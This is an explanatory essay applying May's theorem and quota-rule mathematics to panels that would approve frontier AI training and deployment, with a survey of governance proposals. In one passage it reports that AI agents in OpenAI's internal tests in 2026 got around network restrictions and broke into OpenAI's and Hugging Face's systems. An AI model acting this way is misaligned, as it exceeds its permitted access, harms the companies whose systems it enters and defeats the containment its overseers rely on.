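# Equal votes and small quorums in joint approval of frontier AI training and deployment

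## May's theorem and why it leads to majority rule

A joint approval rule blocks an action, such as training or deploying advanced AI, until enough members of a panel have agreed to it. A frontier training run is the long computation that produces a model at or beyond the level of the best existing ones. The developer feeds a network enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, whether through a public app, in other firms' products or by the developer's own staff inside the company.

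Suppose a frontier training run needs approval from a group of fifteen overseers from different institutions, whose votes count equally. A designer might want fewer than eight approvals to be enough, because overseers travel, fall ill and get held up by their own institutions' procedures, so eight signatures can be slow to collect. But equal votes seem to mean that the larger number wins, which would rule this out because seven is less than half of fifteen. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May published a theorem that comes close to proving that fewer than eight cannot be enough, though how close depends on what "equal" and "enough" mean.

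### Signatories, coalitions and quorums

A signatory is a person or body whose approval counts toward permission, and n is the number of signatories on the panel, here fifteen. An approving coalition is a set of signatories whose joint approval is enough for permission whatever the others do, and a is the size of the smallest one. A blocking coalition is a set of signatories who prevent permission if they all withhold approval, and b is the size of the smallest one.

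Under a t-of-n quota rule, any t of the n signatories can give permission. Under ten-of-fifteen, approval takes a = 10 signatories and blocking takes b = 6, since six who hold back leave only nine to sign. Under five-of-fifteen, a is 5 and b is 11. For every quota rule a + b = n + 1, so lowering the number needed to approve by one raises the number needed to block by one.

In a parliament or a club, "quorum" usually means the number of members who must be present before a meeting can decide anything. Here it means the number of signatures needed for approval. Suppose a panel of fifteen has an attendance quorum of nine and decides by majority vote among those present. Five approvals are enough at a meeting of nine, but those five members are not an approving coalition, because they would lose by five votes to ten if the six absent members came and joined the other four in voting against. The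 opening question is about small groups that can win approval even when everyone else attends and objects.

### What May proved

May represented votes and results as numbers. Each signatory casts +1 to approve, −1 to refuse or 0 to abstain. A voting rule f takes the whole list of votes, v, and returns +1 (approved), −1 (refused) or 0 (a tie). Simple majority returns +1 if there are more +1s than −1s, −1 if there are fewer, and 0 if the numbers are equal. Abstentions don't count, so one approval and fourteen abstentions produce an approval. An approval panel can prevent this by counting every missing signature as a refusal, though that convention already favors refusal. Then fifteen signatories can never tie, simple majority becomes the eight-of-fifteen quota rule, and a and b are both 8.

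May's first condition for a fair rule is anonymity, which means that swapping any two signatories' votes never changes the result. If two of three signatories approve and the third refuses, the result must be the same whichever one refuses. Votes don't have to be secret, so every signature can be public. May wrote that the condition "might well be termed anonymity" and added, "A more usual label is equality". *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) singles out the second remark and disputes that anonymity and equality are the same. It defines a weaker kind of equality, in which signatories have equal roles but their votes need not be interchangeable.

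Neutrality means the rule treats "approve" and "refuse" alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result: f(−v) = −f(v). If two approvals and one refusal produce an approval, two refusals and one approval must produce a refusal.

Positive responsiveness means that added support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour. Suppose a panel has seven approvals, seven refusals and one abstention, and the rule returns a tie. If the abstainer switches to approval, the result must become approval. If the rule had already returned approval before the switch, the result must remain approval.

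May's theorem is that a rule meets all three conditions if and only if it is simple majority. May's paper also had a fourth condition, decisiveness, which requires exactly one result for every possible list of votes. Li (2022), in *Formalizing May's Theorem*, points out that any mathematical function meets this condition by definition, which is why many later statements of the theorem omit it.

A panel that wants to rely on May's theorem has to vote yes or no on one stated proposal, because the theorem covers only two outcomes. May was responding to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had shown shortly before that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable demands. May's aim was "to throw light on Arrow's interesting results" (quoted in Moss and Pedersen, 2026, *The Measurable Majority*). With three options, majority voting can produce a cycle. *A tour of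 social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) gives an example with nine ballots in which A beats B by five votes to four, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by six to three. If A is a full-size training run, B a smaller run and C no run at all, each option loses to one of the others. Arrow also objected that with more than two options May's conditions no longer single out one rule, since both plurality voting and adding up ranks satisfy them.

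### The proof

Any two lists with the same numbers of approvals, refusals and abstentions are reorderings of each other, so a series of swaps turns one into the other. Swaps don't change the result under anonymity, so the result can depend only on the counts.

Equal numbers of approvals and refusals must produce a tie. Suppose there are seven approvals, seven refusals and one abstention, and call the result r. By neutrality, reversing every vote changes the result to −r. But the reversal leaves the counts the same, so by anonymity the result must still be r. Therefore r = −r, so r is 0, a tie.

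The remaining case is unequal counts. Suppose nine signatories approve and six refuse. If three of the nine approvals become abstentions, the count is six to six, a tie. We can then restore the three approvals one at a time. By positive responsiveness, the first breaks the tie in favour of approval and the other two add support to an option already winning, so nine to six is an approval. The same steps work for any surplus, and Hansen (2009) writes them as an induction on the gap between the two counts in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. If refusals lead, we can reverse every vote, apply the result for approvals and reverse again. Conversely, simple majority meets all three conditions, as is easy to check.

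This proof uses abstentions as an intermediate step, so it doesn't apply to a panel whose members can only sign or not sign. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, covers that case for an odd panel and a rule that never ties. Suppose that seven approvals beat eight refusals. By neutrality and anonymity, any seven refusals would then beat any eight approvals. If one of the eight refusers switched to approval, approval would lose because it had gained a supporter. So seven approvals cannot beat eight refusals. Li has also written out May's theorem, including abstentions, in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

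Ties are a further difficulty for an even panel. If sixteen signatories split eight to eight, the second step of the proof requires the result to be a tie. Manning notes that no rule without ties can be anonymous, neutral and responsive when the number of voters is even. Moss and Pedersen describe the usual solution, a designated tie-breaker. Eight signatures then suffice only if that member's is among them. This resolves ties but makes that member's vote worth more than the others'.

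### A rule that fails each condition

May claimed that his conditions are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the rest. One can prove this for a given condition by finding a rule that breaks it but satisfies the others. Each of the examples that follow is also a possible design for the panel.

The chair could have two votes, as in one of Hansen's examples. If the chair and six colleagues then approve and the other eight members refuse, the vote is tied at eight to eight. If the chair and one of those eight switch sides, the panel refuses by nine votes to seven. Seven people approve in both cases, but the result depends on who they are, so anonymity fails, while neutrality and responsiveness both hold. If the chair has three votes, the chair and six colleagues win by nine votes to eight, so a is 7. With fifteen votes, the chair can approve alone. So fewer than eight people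 can be enough to approve, but such a panel does not count its members equally.

A two-thirds rule, which requires approvals to be more than twice the refusals and declares a tie when they are exactly twice, violates neutrality. With nine approvals and six refusals, the panel refuses. If every vote is reversed, there are six approvals and nine refusals, and the panel still refuses, whereas a neutral rule would reverse the decision. Every vote still counts equally, and extra support still only helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as a case where such a tilt may be justified. Whether a training run deserves a similar presumption, in either direction, is a separate design choice.

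For responsiveness, the crudest example is a rule that returns a tie on every list of votes. It is perfectly anonymous and perfectly neutral, and no amount of support moves it. Hansen has a less silly one: approve if all approve, refuse if all refuse, and otherwise tie. Twelve to three is a tie under this rule, and so is thirteen to two, although support has grown. (A real panel would find that its ties are not neutral in practice. A run that needs permission and gets a tie does not start.)

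Some authors drop the tie-breaking half of responsiveness and require only that added support never hurt an option. Manning does this and so has to restate the theorem to say that majority rule produces the fewest ties of any rule that meets the conditions.

Each condition reduces the number of possible rules for fifteen signatories who can only approve or refuse. There are 2^15, or 32,768, possible lists of votes, and a rule may return any of three results on each, which makes 3^32,768 rules, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Anonymity means that only the number of approvals matters. That number runs from 0 to 15, which leaves 3^16 rules, about 43 million. Neutrality means that the result at seven approvals fixes the result at eight, the result at six fixes the one at nine, and so on. Only eight cases can then be chosen freely, which leaves 6,561 rules. If added support must never hurt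 an option, nine rules remain. Grossi's version of the theorem shows that these are the quotas from eight to sixteen, applied to both sides, so that an option wins when it reaches the quota and the panel ties when neither does. A quota of sixteen can never be reached, so that rule always ties. Adding the tie-breaking requirement leaves only the quota of eight.

### Why a quorum below half costs a condition

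None of those nine rules lets seven signatories approve against the wishes of the rest. This suggests that responsiveness is not what rules out a small quorum, and a direct argument confirms it.

Suppose some seven signatories out of fifteen are an approving coalition. By anonymity, any other seven are also an approving coalition. By neutrality, any seven who all vote to refuse can force a refusal. If seven signatories approve and seven others refuse, the rule would have to return both "approved" and "refused" for the same list of votes, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for an approving coalition of size a on a panel of n signatories whenever two separate groups of size a fit inside the panel, that is, whenever a is at most n/2. Anonymity and neutrality therefore require a to be more than n/2. The argument does not use responsiveness.

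So a designer who wants a quorum below half has to give up anonymity or neutrality. Giving up responsiveness alone allows such a quorum only in forms not worth having. One is the inverse majority rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a far-fetched example, where the option that a majority rejects wins. On a panel of fifteen, seven approvals would allow a training run, but an eighth would block it.

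A designer can allow a small quorum by giving up either anonymity or neutrality. A five-of-fifteen quota keeps every signature interchangeable but gives up neutrality, because five approvals beat ten refusals while five refusals do not beat ten approvals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a wrongly approved run is than a wrongly refused one, which the mathematics of equal votes cannot determine. A designer who insists on neutrality has to relax anonymity instead. Giving the chair three votes is one way to do this, but a rule can also make the result depend on which signatories sign together without giving any of them a better position than the rest.

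## Who can approve or stop a frontier model today, and what joint approval has been proposed

The designer of an approval panel has to choose what the panel votes on and who may vote, both of which May's theorem takes as given. Developers make several separate decisions that carry risk, and outsiders today have little formal say in any of them.

### Four decisions a panel could control

A panel could control whether a company starts a training run, continues it past a checkpoint, uses the model internally, or releases it to the public. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, which evaluators can test before the run continues.

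Signatories deciding whether to approve a training run would be judging a forecast and a plan, because there would be no model to test yet. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release. They have therefore used the amount of computation as a rough stand-in for danger, and the usual threshold at the time was 10^26 arithmetic operations. Belfield suggests that a developer might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, covering the capabilities it expects, its security and its plans for testing.

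A panel voting at a checkpoint would have some evidence, though people might not understand it yet. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A panel that voted only on public releases would have had nothing to vote on during those two months, and one that voted at a checkpoint in June might well have approved because the engineers did not yet understand what they had seen.

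Internal use needs its own decision because a company can use an unreleased model to help develop its next one. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research meant to make future models more capable. Public release gives many more people access to the model. If the company also publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, nobody can take the model back.

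Each signer should therefore state which decision they are approving. Approval to train is based on a forecast of what the model will be like, so it would be strange to count it as approval to release a model that turned out differently.

### Testing, auditing, vetoing and approving

Testing measures what a model can do, and auditing checks whether a company follows the safety practices that it has described or that the law requires. A company can do badly on either and still go ahead, unless somebody else has the power to stop it. If somebody holds a veto, a training run proceeds unless they object. Under joint approval, the run proceeds only if enough signatories approve it. The size of the quorum matters only under joint approval, because the other arrangements don't require anyone to collect signatures.

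Most of what governments and companies call oversight is testing or auditing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a system in which companies build the models and make the decisions, while evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but can't stop it. As far as they could see in October 2026, no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything.

### Approval inside and between companies

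Developers make most decisions about training and deploying frontier models alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 left the final judgment on safeguards to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. If both had to agree, this was a two-of-two quota, but both worked for the company seeking approval. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group made recommendations and the company's leadership made the decision.

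Companies sometimes delay or pause their own training. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September. Each company made its decision alone and could have reversed it alone.

The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up together, came closer to joint approval. Microsoft (2023) told the British government how it worked. The board reviewed any model that crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on, before the model was first released or before it was used in further products. Staff gave the board detailed records of how they had identified and reduced the risks, including adversarial test results. The board's processes date from 2021, and it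 reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product. In its 2023 account, Microsoft did not say how many members each company appointed, how they voted or whether one company could block the other. If each could, the board was a two-of-two panel for releases. The board did not decide whether training could start, and both companies had a commercial interest in its decisions.

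In October 2025 the same two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. Reaching AGI would have changed the companies' contractual rights, so the panel would have settled a question of fact between them. Its verdict would not have permitted or stopped a training run. The companies did not give the panel's size or voting rule when they announced the agreement.

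A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is closer in form. The institute ran it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and each party could approve or deny a computation before it ran. If one denial was enough to block the computation, the rule was unanimity. The computation was a model evaluation, so the parties were agreeing on what each could learn from the others, and they lost very little if one refused. The trial shows that mutual consent can work technically, but not that a developer would accept it for a frontier training run, where a refusal could cost the company billions of dollars.

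### Proposals on the table in late 2026

The best-known proposals for letting a government stop frontier models come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) follows the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could be a government agency or private firms that the government authorizes and inspects, so different bodies could handle testing and blocking.

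The June plan covered deployment only. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" (quoted by Stanton). This extends the power to at least three of the four decisions, and probably to the fourth, checkpoints. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the source of the quotation, also calls for risk assessments, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and some control over the pace of the whole industry. To control that pace, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computation. A qualified agency would hold back any model that became too capable for its safeguards.

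Parekh calls the combination "close to a license to train". But a license would make a training run wait until the agency approved it, whereas a blocking power would let the run proceed unless the agency objected. Mandatory testing before training would reduce this difference. Either way, a single agency decides, and neither Stanton's nor Parekh's account of the plan includes a voting rule for the agency's officials.

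On the same day, November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Parekh summarizes it, developers would raise those limits only as safeguards are shown to work, and OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or enforcement. OpenAI had asked for more in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. OpenAI also endorsed a measure that would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Altman and Amodei have both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke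 and colleagues observe that such evaluators can see a great deal and still have no way to stop a run.

The White House has secured outside auditors, but their objections do not stop a model. Company leaders signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

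Congress has not gone further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Talks in the Senate Commerce Committee continued in September without a consensus (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton to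 expect the president to veto anything they pass.

The dispute over state laws affects the number of approvers. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If several states then gave their own regulators the power to block, any one of those regulators could block a developer that needed to operate in all of those states. The developer would in effect need unanimous approval from the regulators, although no legislature had chosen a unanimity rule.

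### Proposals that come closer to joint approval

Belfield describes how approval could develop from the reporting duties that existed in 2024. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's permission, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Regulators could also delay a release until the company had run more tests, added safeguards or trained the model further. The proposal covers both training and release, but requires only one regulator's approval.

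Belfield proposes "multiparty control", in which the chips for a frontier run would start working only after all the parties had approved the job cryptographically. Belfield calls this "akin to distributing a veto". On a panel of fifteen, all fifteen members would have to approve a run (a = 15) and any one could block it (b = 1). No group of conspirators could start a run without the rest, but one signatory who was ill, stubborn or bribed could stop every run. Belfield wants the scheme mainly to make stolen or diverted chips useless. Unanimity does no harm for that purpose, but it is a much harsher rule for approving ordinary work.

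Belfield comes closest to discussing voting rules, in a proposal for a joint frontier project run by the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The participating states could decide by consensus, by simple majority with one vote each, or by weighted votes, as in the International Monetary Fund, where larger contributors get more votes. With fifteen states, consensus would again need all fifteen, and a simple majority would be May's eight-of-fifteen rule. Weighted votes could let fewer than eight states approve, but they violate anonymity, as the chair's three votes do.

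Belfield names the UN Security Council as the model for consensus, which is not quite right. A substantive resolution needs votes in favor from nine of the Council's fifteen members, which is more than half, and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. The members' roles are unequal because one permanent member can defeat a resolution alone, while seven of the other ten must abstain or vote against it to do the same.

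Belfield expects none of these rules to be adopted, because they all risk gridlock or an outvoted United States. The more likely arrangement is that the US government decides, while allies and companies receive notice, give advice, and can object or leave. Belfield still thinks including them would make it harder to start a run in secret, since several governments would know about it, and would make a very risky step less likely than if one decision-maker acted alone. Notice is enough for the first advantage, but the second is weaker without a vote, since a government can hear its allies' objections and still go ahead.

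Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access and money from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. One person on the team, who would not report to the chief executive, could stop any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The proposal also includes a brief emergency stop that only the outside body could extend, and a fast appeal for the company.

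This is a veto, since a run proceeds if the supervisor keeps quiet. The authors compare it with a rocket launch, where mission control polls every station and one "no-go" holds the rocket. They do not give a voting rule for stops or for extending them. The outside body would have five to seven members, and the one threshold in the plan is for dismissing a member, which takes a majority of the others, so four of the remaining six on a body of seven. The authors ask laboratories only to publish who holds which powers for now. The stop would come later by contract, and would bind only after a set number of laboratories had signed, though they leave the number open. (Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.)

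None of these proposals combines equal roles for panel members with a quorum of less than half the panel. The precedents cover single regulators, vetoes and unanimity, so a designer who wants such a quorum will have to take the rule from the mathematics of voting.

### The dispute over blocking powers

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and others in the industry would rather get the engineering right inside companies and have independent evaluators ask questions, as financial auditors do. Others are suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive after a federal bill it had drafted leaked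 in October.

The suspicion is well founded, because oversight is expensive for developers of any size and the largest laboratories can most easily afford it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this, and propose scaling the rules to a model's capability and keeping the laboratories from writing them. Belfield similarly notes that thresholds exempt smaller training runs and in 2024 affected only a few companies, once or twice a year. Votes at checkpoints and on internal use would make approvals more frequent than that.

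Capture can also happen after the rules are in place. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions while the firm approved its accounts, and the American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both cases in arguing for pooled funding, fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor may take a job at a laboratory. They acknowledge that supervisors would still depend on the laboratories for access and expertise. A panel drawn from several institutions would help, provided the quorum is large enough that a company would have to capture more than one of them.

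Amodei's June essay fairly presents the case against early regulation. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until they are hard to control. Amodei replies that the dangers are now specific enough to test for, and would limit the blocking power to the four named risks, with protection against political favoritism. The plan is meant to cause some delay. Amodei answers the objection that this would help China by arguing that the United States can slow Chinese developers too, by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by guarding its own models against theft. Amodei considers voluntary restraint inadequate because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

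Mowshowitz makes the opposite criticism, that even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an approval body that held every company to that standard would approve runs it should refuse. The body might also fail to refuse runs that fell short of its own standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

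## Choosing the default: approval and refusal need not be treated alike

If a training run needs permission and the panel does nothing, the run does not start. Refusal is therefore the default, the result that stands until enough people act to change it. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, note that a default can win even if nobody votes for it.

Neutrality is therefore the first of May's conditions to question. Without anonymity, some signatories' votes could count for less than a colleague's, and they may reasonably object. It is less obvious why the two outcomes, "run" and "no run", should get the equal treatment that neutrality requires. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2026), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, call neutrality an important principle of fairness where the options stand for people whom discrimination could harm, such as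 political candidates or job applicants. Two developers who apply to the same panel are in a similar position, and the panel should hold both to the same quota, but that quota can still make approval harder or easier than refusal.

### Any quota from one to fifteen

Suppose each of the fifteen signatories either signs or does not, and the run either gets permission or does not. By anonymity, only the number of signatures matters. Suppose also that an extra signature can never turn an approval into a refusal (monotonicity). Then, apart from two useless rules that always or never give permission, every possible rule is a t-of-n quota, which gives permission when at least t signatories sign. There are fifteen such quotas, from a single signature to unanimity.

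In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove a more general version for groups that vote on several connected statements and may set a different threshold for each. They also assume that the result on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement.

A small quorum alone is therefore no reason to give up anonymity. Its drawback, when a = t and b = n − t + 1, is that stopping a run takes more people.

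Refusal can be treated as a motion with its own threshold. Dietrich and List show that a group accepts exactly one of a statement and its denial, whatever the votes, only if the two thresholds add up to one more than the number of voters. On a panel of fifteen they must add up to 16, so a threshold of five for approval requires eleven for refusal, and only eight and eight treats approval and refusal alike. Thresholds of ten and ten would leave the panel undecided whenever six to nine members approved, and the panel would often accept both motions if the thresholds were five and five.

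Goodin and List describe the resulting choice as a trilemma. A designer might want a minority to be able to block, both options to face the same threshold, and no ties except when the votes are equal. A rule can meet any two of these aims, but not all three. Accepting more ties doesn't help an approval panel much, because a tie is in effect a refusal. If six of fifteen signatories can stop a run, the rule will in practice favor refusal.

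### Where minorities already decide

*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) collects American examples of rules that let fewer than half the members of a body act. One fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a recorded vote, sixteen senators can file a petition to close debate, and four of the nine Supreme Court justices can put a case on the Court's agenda. Vermeule argues that such rules are useful because they let a minority hold the majority publicly accountable.

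In these cases the minority gets a hearing, a recorded vote or a place on the agenda, and the majority still decides the substance. *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025) explains that any five justices can dismiss a case from the docket even if the four who wanted it strongly object. An approval panel could copy this by letting any five signatories start a training run and any eight end it. The five would not strictly be an approving coalition, because the others could overrule them, and *a* would still be 8. But a run could begin while most of the panel was travelling, which is much of what the designer wanted.

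The arrangement depends on the majority being able to undo what the minority did. A developer can halt a training run, though the money already spent is lost, but nobody can recall published weights. Vermeule, however, suggests reserving minority decisions for actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information to the public, so that a later majority can't undo them. That makes sense when legislators want documents from the executive, but for the release of a frontier model it would give the smallest quorum to the decision where a mistake is hardest to correct.

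### Two rival runs and one compute allowance

Quotas of half the panel or less can also let a panel grant conflicting permissions. Suppose the government caps frontier training at 10^27 operations per quarter, and two developers each apply for a run of 6 × 10^26. Either run fits under the cap, but the two together exceed it. Under five-of-fifteen, five signatories could approve one run while five others approved the second. The panel would then have approved two runs that could not both go ahead under the cap, even though no signatory had approved both.

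With a quota of eight among fifteen people, two runs cannot both be approved unless somebody signs for both, because two separate groups of eight would need sixteen people. In general, two groups of size t drawn from n people share at least 2t − n members. Approving coalitions are called overlapping coalitions when every two of them share at least one signatory. Overlap prevents both runs from being approved only if the shared signatory refuses to sign for both, and that has to be enforced.

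With more than two applicants, even a majority quota can approve runs that together exceed the cap. Suppose three developers each want 4 × 10^26 operations, so that any two runs fit but all three do not. If each run needs ten of the fifteen members, a two-thirds majority, the panel could still approve all three. That takes thirty signatures, which the members can supply by each signing for two runs, and so each staying within the cap. A quota of eleven prevents this, since 33 signatures would require at least one member to sign for all three. Dietrich and List's general result is that if any z − 1 of z proposals are compatible but all z are not, a common quota on a panel of n members must be greater than n − n/z. The quotas can also differ between runs. Two rival runs only need quotas that add up to more than fifteen, so one could need five signatures if the other needed eleven, but the panel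 would then no longer be treating the developers alike.

The panel could instead consider the applications in order and reject any that conflict with one already approved. Dietrich and List call this a sequential quota rule. It never produces a contradiction, but the order may decide the result. If approval takes five of fifteen votes and each rival run has five signatories behind it, the first application considered succeeds. Whoever sets the agenda then chooses the winner, and if applications are considered first come, first served, developers have a reason to apply before finishing their safety work. A quota of eight removes the problem for two rivals, because they cannot both reach it.

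A vote on a single yes-or-no permission cannot produce contradictory decisions. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) makes this point about votes on a single proposal, where either some winning coalition unanimously supports the proposal or none does. If two separate groups of five both sign for the same run, the run has ten signatures when it needed only five.

A designer therefore has to ask whether the panel will ever issue permissions that exclude each other, as with the compute allowance, or orders that reverse each other, as with a stop order. If any five signatories could start a run and any five could halt it, two separate groups of five could give contradictory instructions. Where such conflicts are possible, the approving coalitions should overlap, or some other rule must settle which decision counts. Otherwise, a quota below half is logically sound, though it may be unwise for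 other reasons.

### Small blocking groups need large approving groups

Rules that give signatories equal roles without making their votes interchangeable can have smaller approving and blocking coalitions at the same time than quota rules allow, but there is still a limit. It applies to every equitable rule, meaning a rule under which some relabelling of the panel moves any signatory into any other's place and leaves every result unchanged. The limit is

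a × b ≥ n.

To prove it, let A be a smallest approving coalition, with a members, and B a smallest blocking coalition, with b members. A and B must share at least one signatory. Otherwise everyone in A could sign while everyone in B held back, and the rule would have to both permit and prevent the run.

We can relabel the panel in every way that leaves the results unchanged. Each relabelling turns A into an approving coalition of the same size, which must also share at least one member with B. The average number of shared members over all these relabellings is therefore at least 1.

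We can also work out the average directly. Over all the relabellings, each member of A lands in each of the n places equally often. (If we follow each relabelling that puts a member in place 4 with one fixed relabelling that moves place 4 to place 9, we get every relabelling that puts the member in place 9 exactly once, so there are equally many of both.) Since b of the n places belong to B, each member of A lands in B in a fraction b/n of the cases. A has a members, so A and B share a × b/n members on average. This average must be at least 1, so a × b ≥ n.

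The argument adapts a lemma from Bartholdi and colleagues, who compare a winning coalition with relabelled copies of itself. Comparing the winning coalition with a blocking coalition instead removes the need for neutrality. The proof still needs equal roles, as an example from Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou shows. Seven professors choose between two job candidates. The two full professors have four votes each, the two associate professors two each and the three assistant professors one each, and eight of the fifteen votes are enough to win. The two full professors can together carry or block a candidate, so a and b are both 2, and their product is 4, which is less than the number of panel members.

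For fifteen signatories with equal roles, the inequality gives these minimum sizes:

| Smallest blocking coalition (b) | Fewest approvals allowed by a × b ≥ 15 | Approvals under a quota rule with the same b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |

If one member can veto a run, all fifteen must approve it. This follows even without the inequality, because members have equal roles, so if one has a veto, they all do. If some pair of members can together block a run, at least eight members must approve it, however the designer arranges the panel.

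Under one rule with exactly those numbers, the fifteen signatories are arranged in a circle, and any two neighbors can block a run by both withholding approval. Eight signatures are enough if they come from every other seat, with one pair of neighbors where the circle closes. But if the eight signers are in a row, the other seven are also in a row and can block the run. With thirteen signatures, the run goes ahead unless the two missing signatories are neighbors, which is true of 15 of the 105 possible pairs. Under a quota rule with b = 2, any two missing signatures would stop it.

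Five approvals can be enough when b is 3. If the signatories come from five institutions with three members each, and a run needs at least one signature from every institution, then five people can approve it and the three members of any institution can block it. The product of five and three is exactly fifteen, the number of signatories. The table gives only minimum values, so the row with four and four does not show that a rule with those values exists.

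A designer worried about dangerous runs will want b to be small, so that a few objectors can stop a run, while one worried about delay will want a to be small. Under the inequality, a and b cannot both be below four on a panel of fifteen.

### How neutrality links approving and blocking

Under a neutral rule, any group that can force an approval can force a refusal by voting the other way, so b can't be larger than a. If the rule never ties, a and b are equal, because a group that can prevent approval can then force a refusal, and so can force an approval by reversing its votes. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou express this by saying that a set of voters contains a winning coalition exactly when it shares a member with every winning coalition.

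Under a neutral rule, if five signatories can approve a run against ten opponents, the same five can refuse one against ten supporters. Under the five-of-fifteen quota, by contrast, refusal takes eleven. A cautious designer who has to accept a small quorum may therefore prefer a neutral rule, even though it gives running and not running equal standing. Neutrality also guarantees that any two winning coalitions share a member, since two separate ones could force opposite results. It makes a and b equal, so the inequality becomes a² ≥ n, which gives the square-root limit on small quorums.

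The disadvantage is that small groups can now obstruct. If the five who can approve all come from one region or one school of thought, they can also hold up every run they dislike.

### Reasons for favoring refusal

Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, lists three grounds for giving up neutrality. One option may be a right that a majority should not be able to remove. The correct answer may be known independently, for example from experts. Or one kind of mistake may be worse than the other, as with convicting the innocent. Przeworski includes caution about replacing a known state of the world with something new under this third ground, and the case for making frontier training hard to approve rests mainly on it.

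May's theorem is sometimes used to argue against supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that a breach of neutrality shows only that favoring one option needs a justification. It argues, for example, that special interests push disproportionately for government spending, so a higher threshold for spending laws offsets their influence. A similar argument could apply to an approval panel, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake will lobby for a training run much harder than the public will lobby against it.

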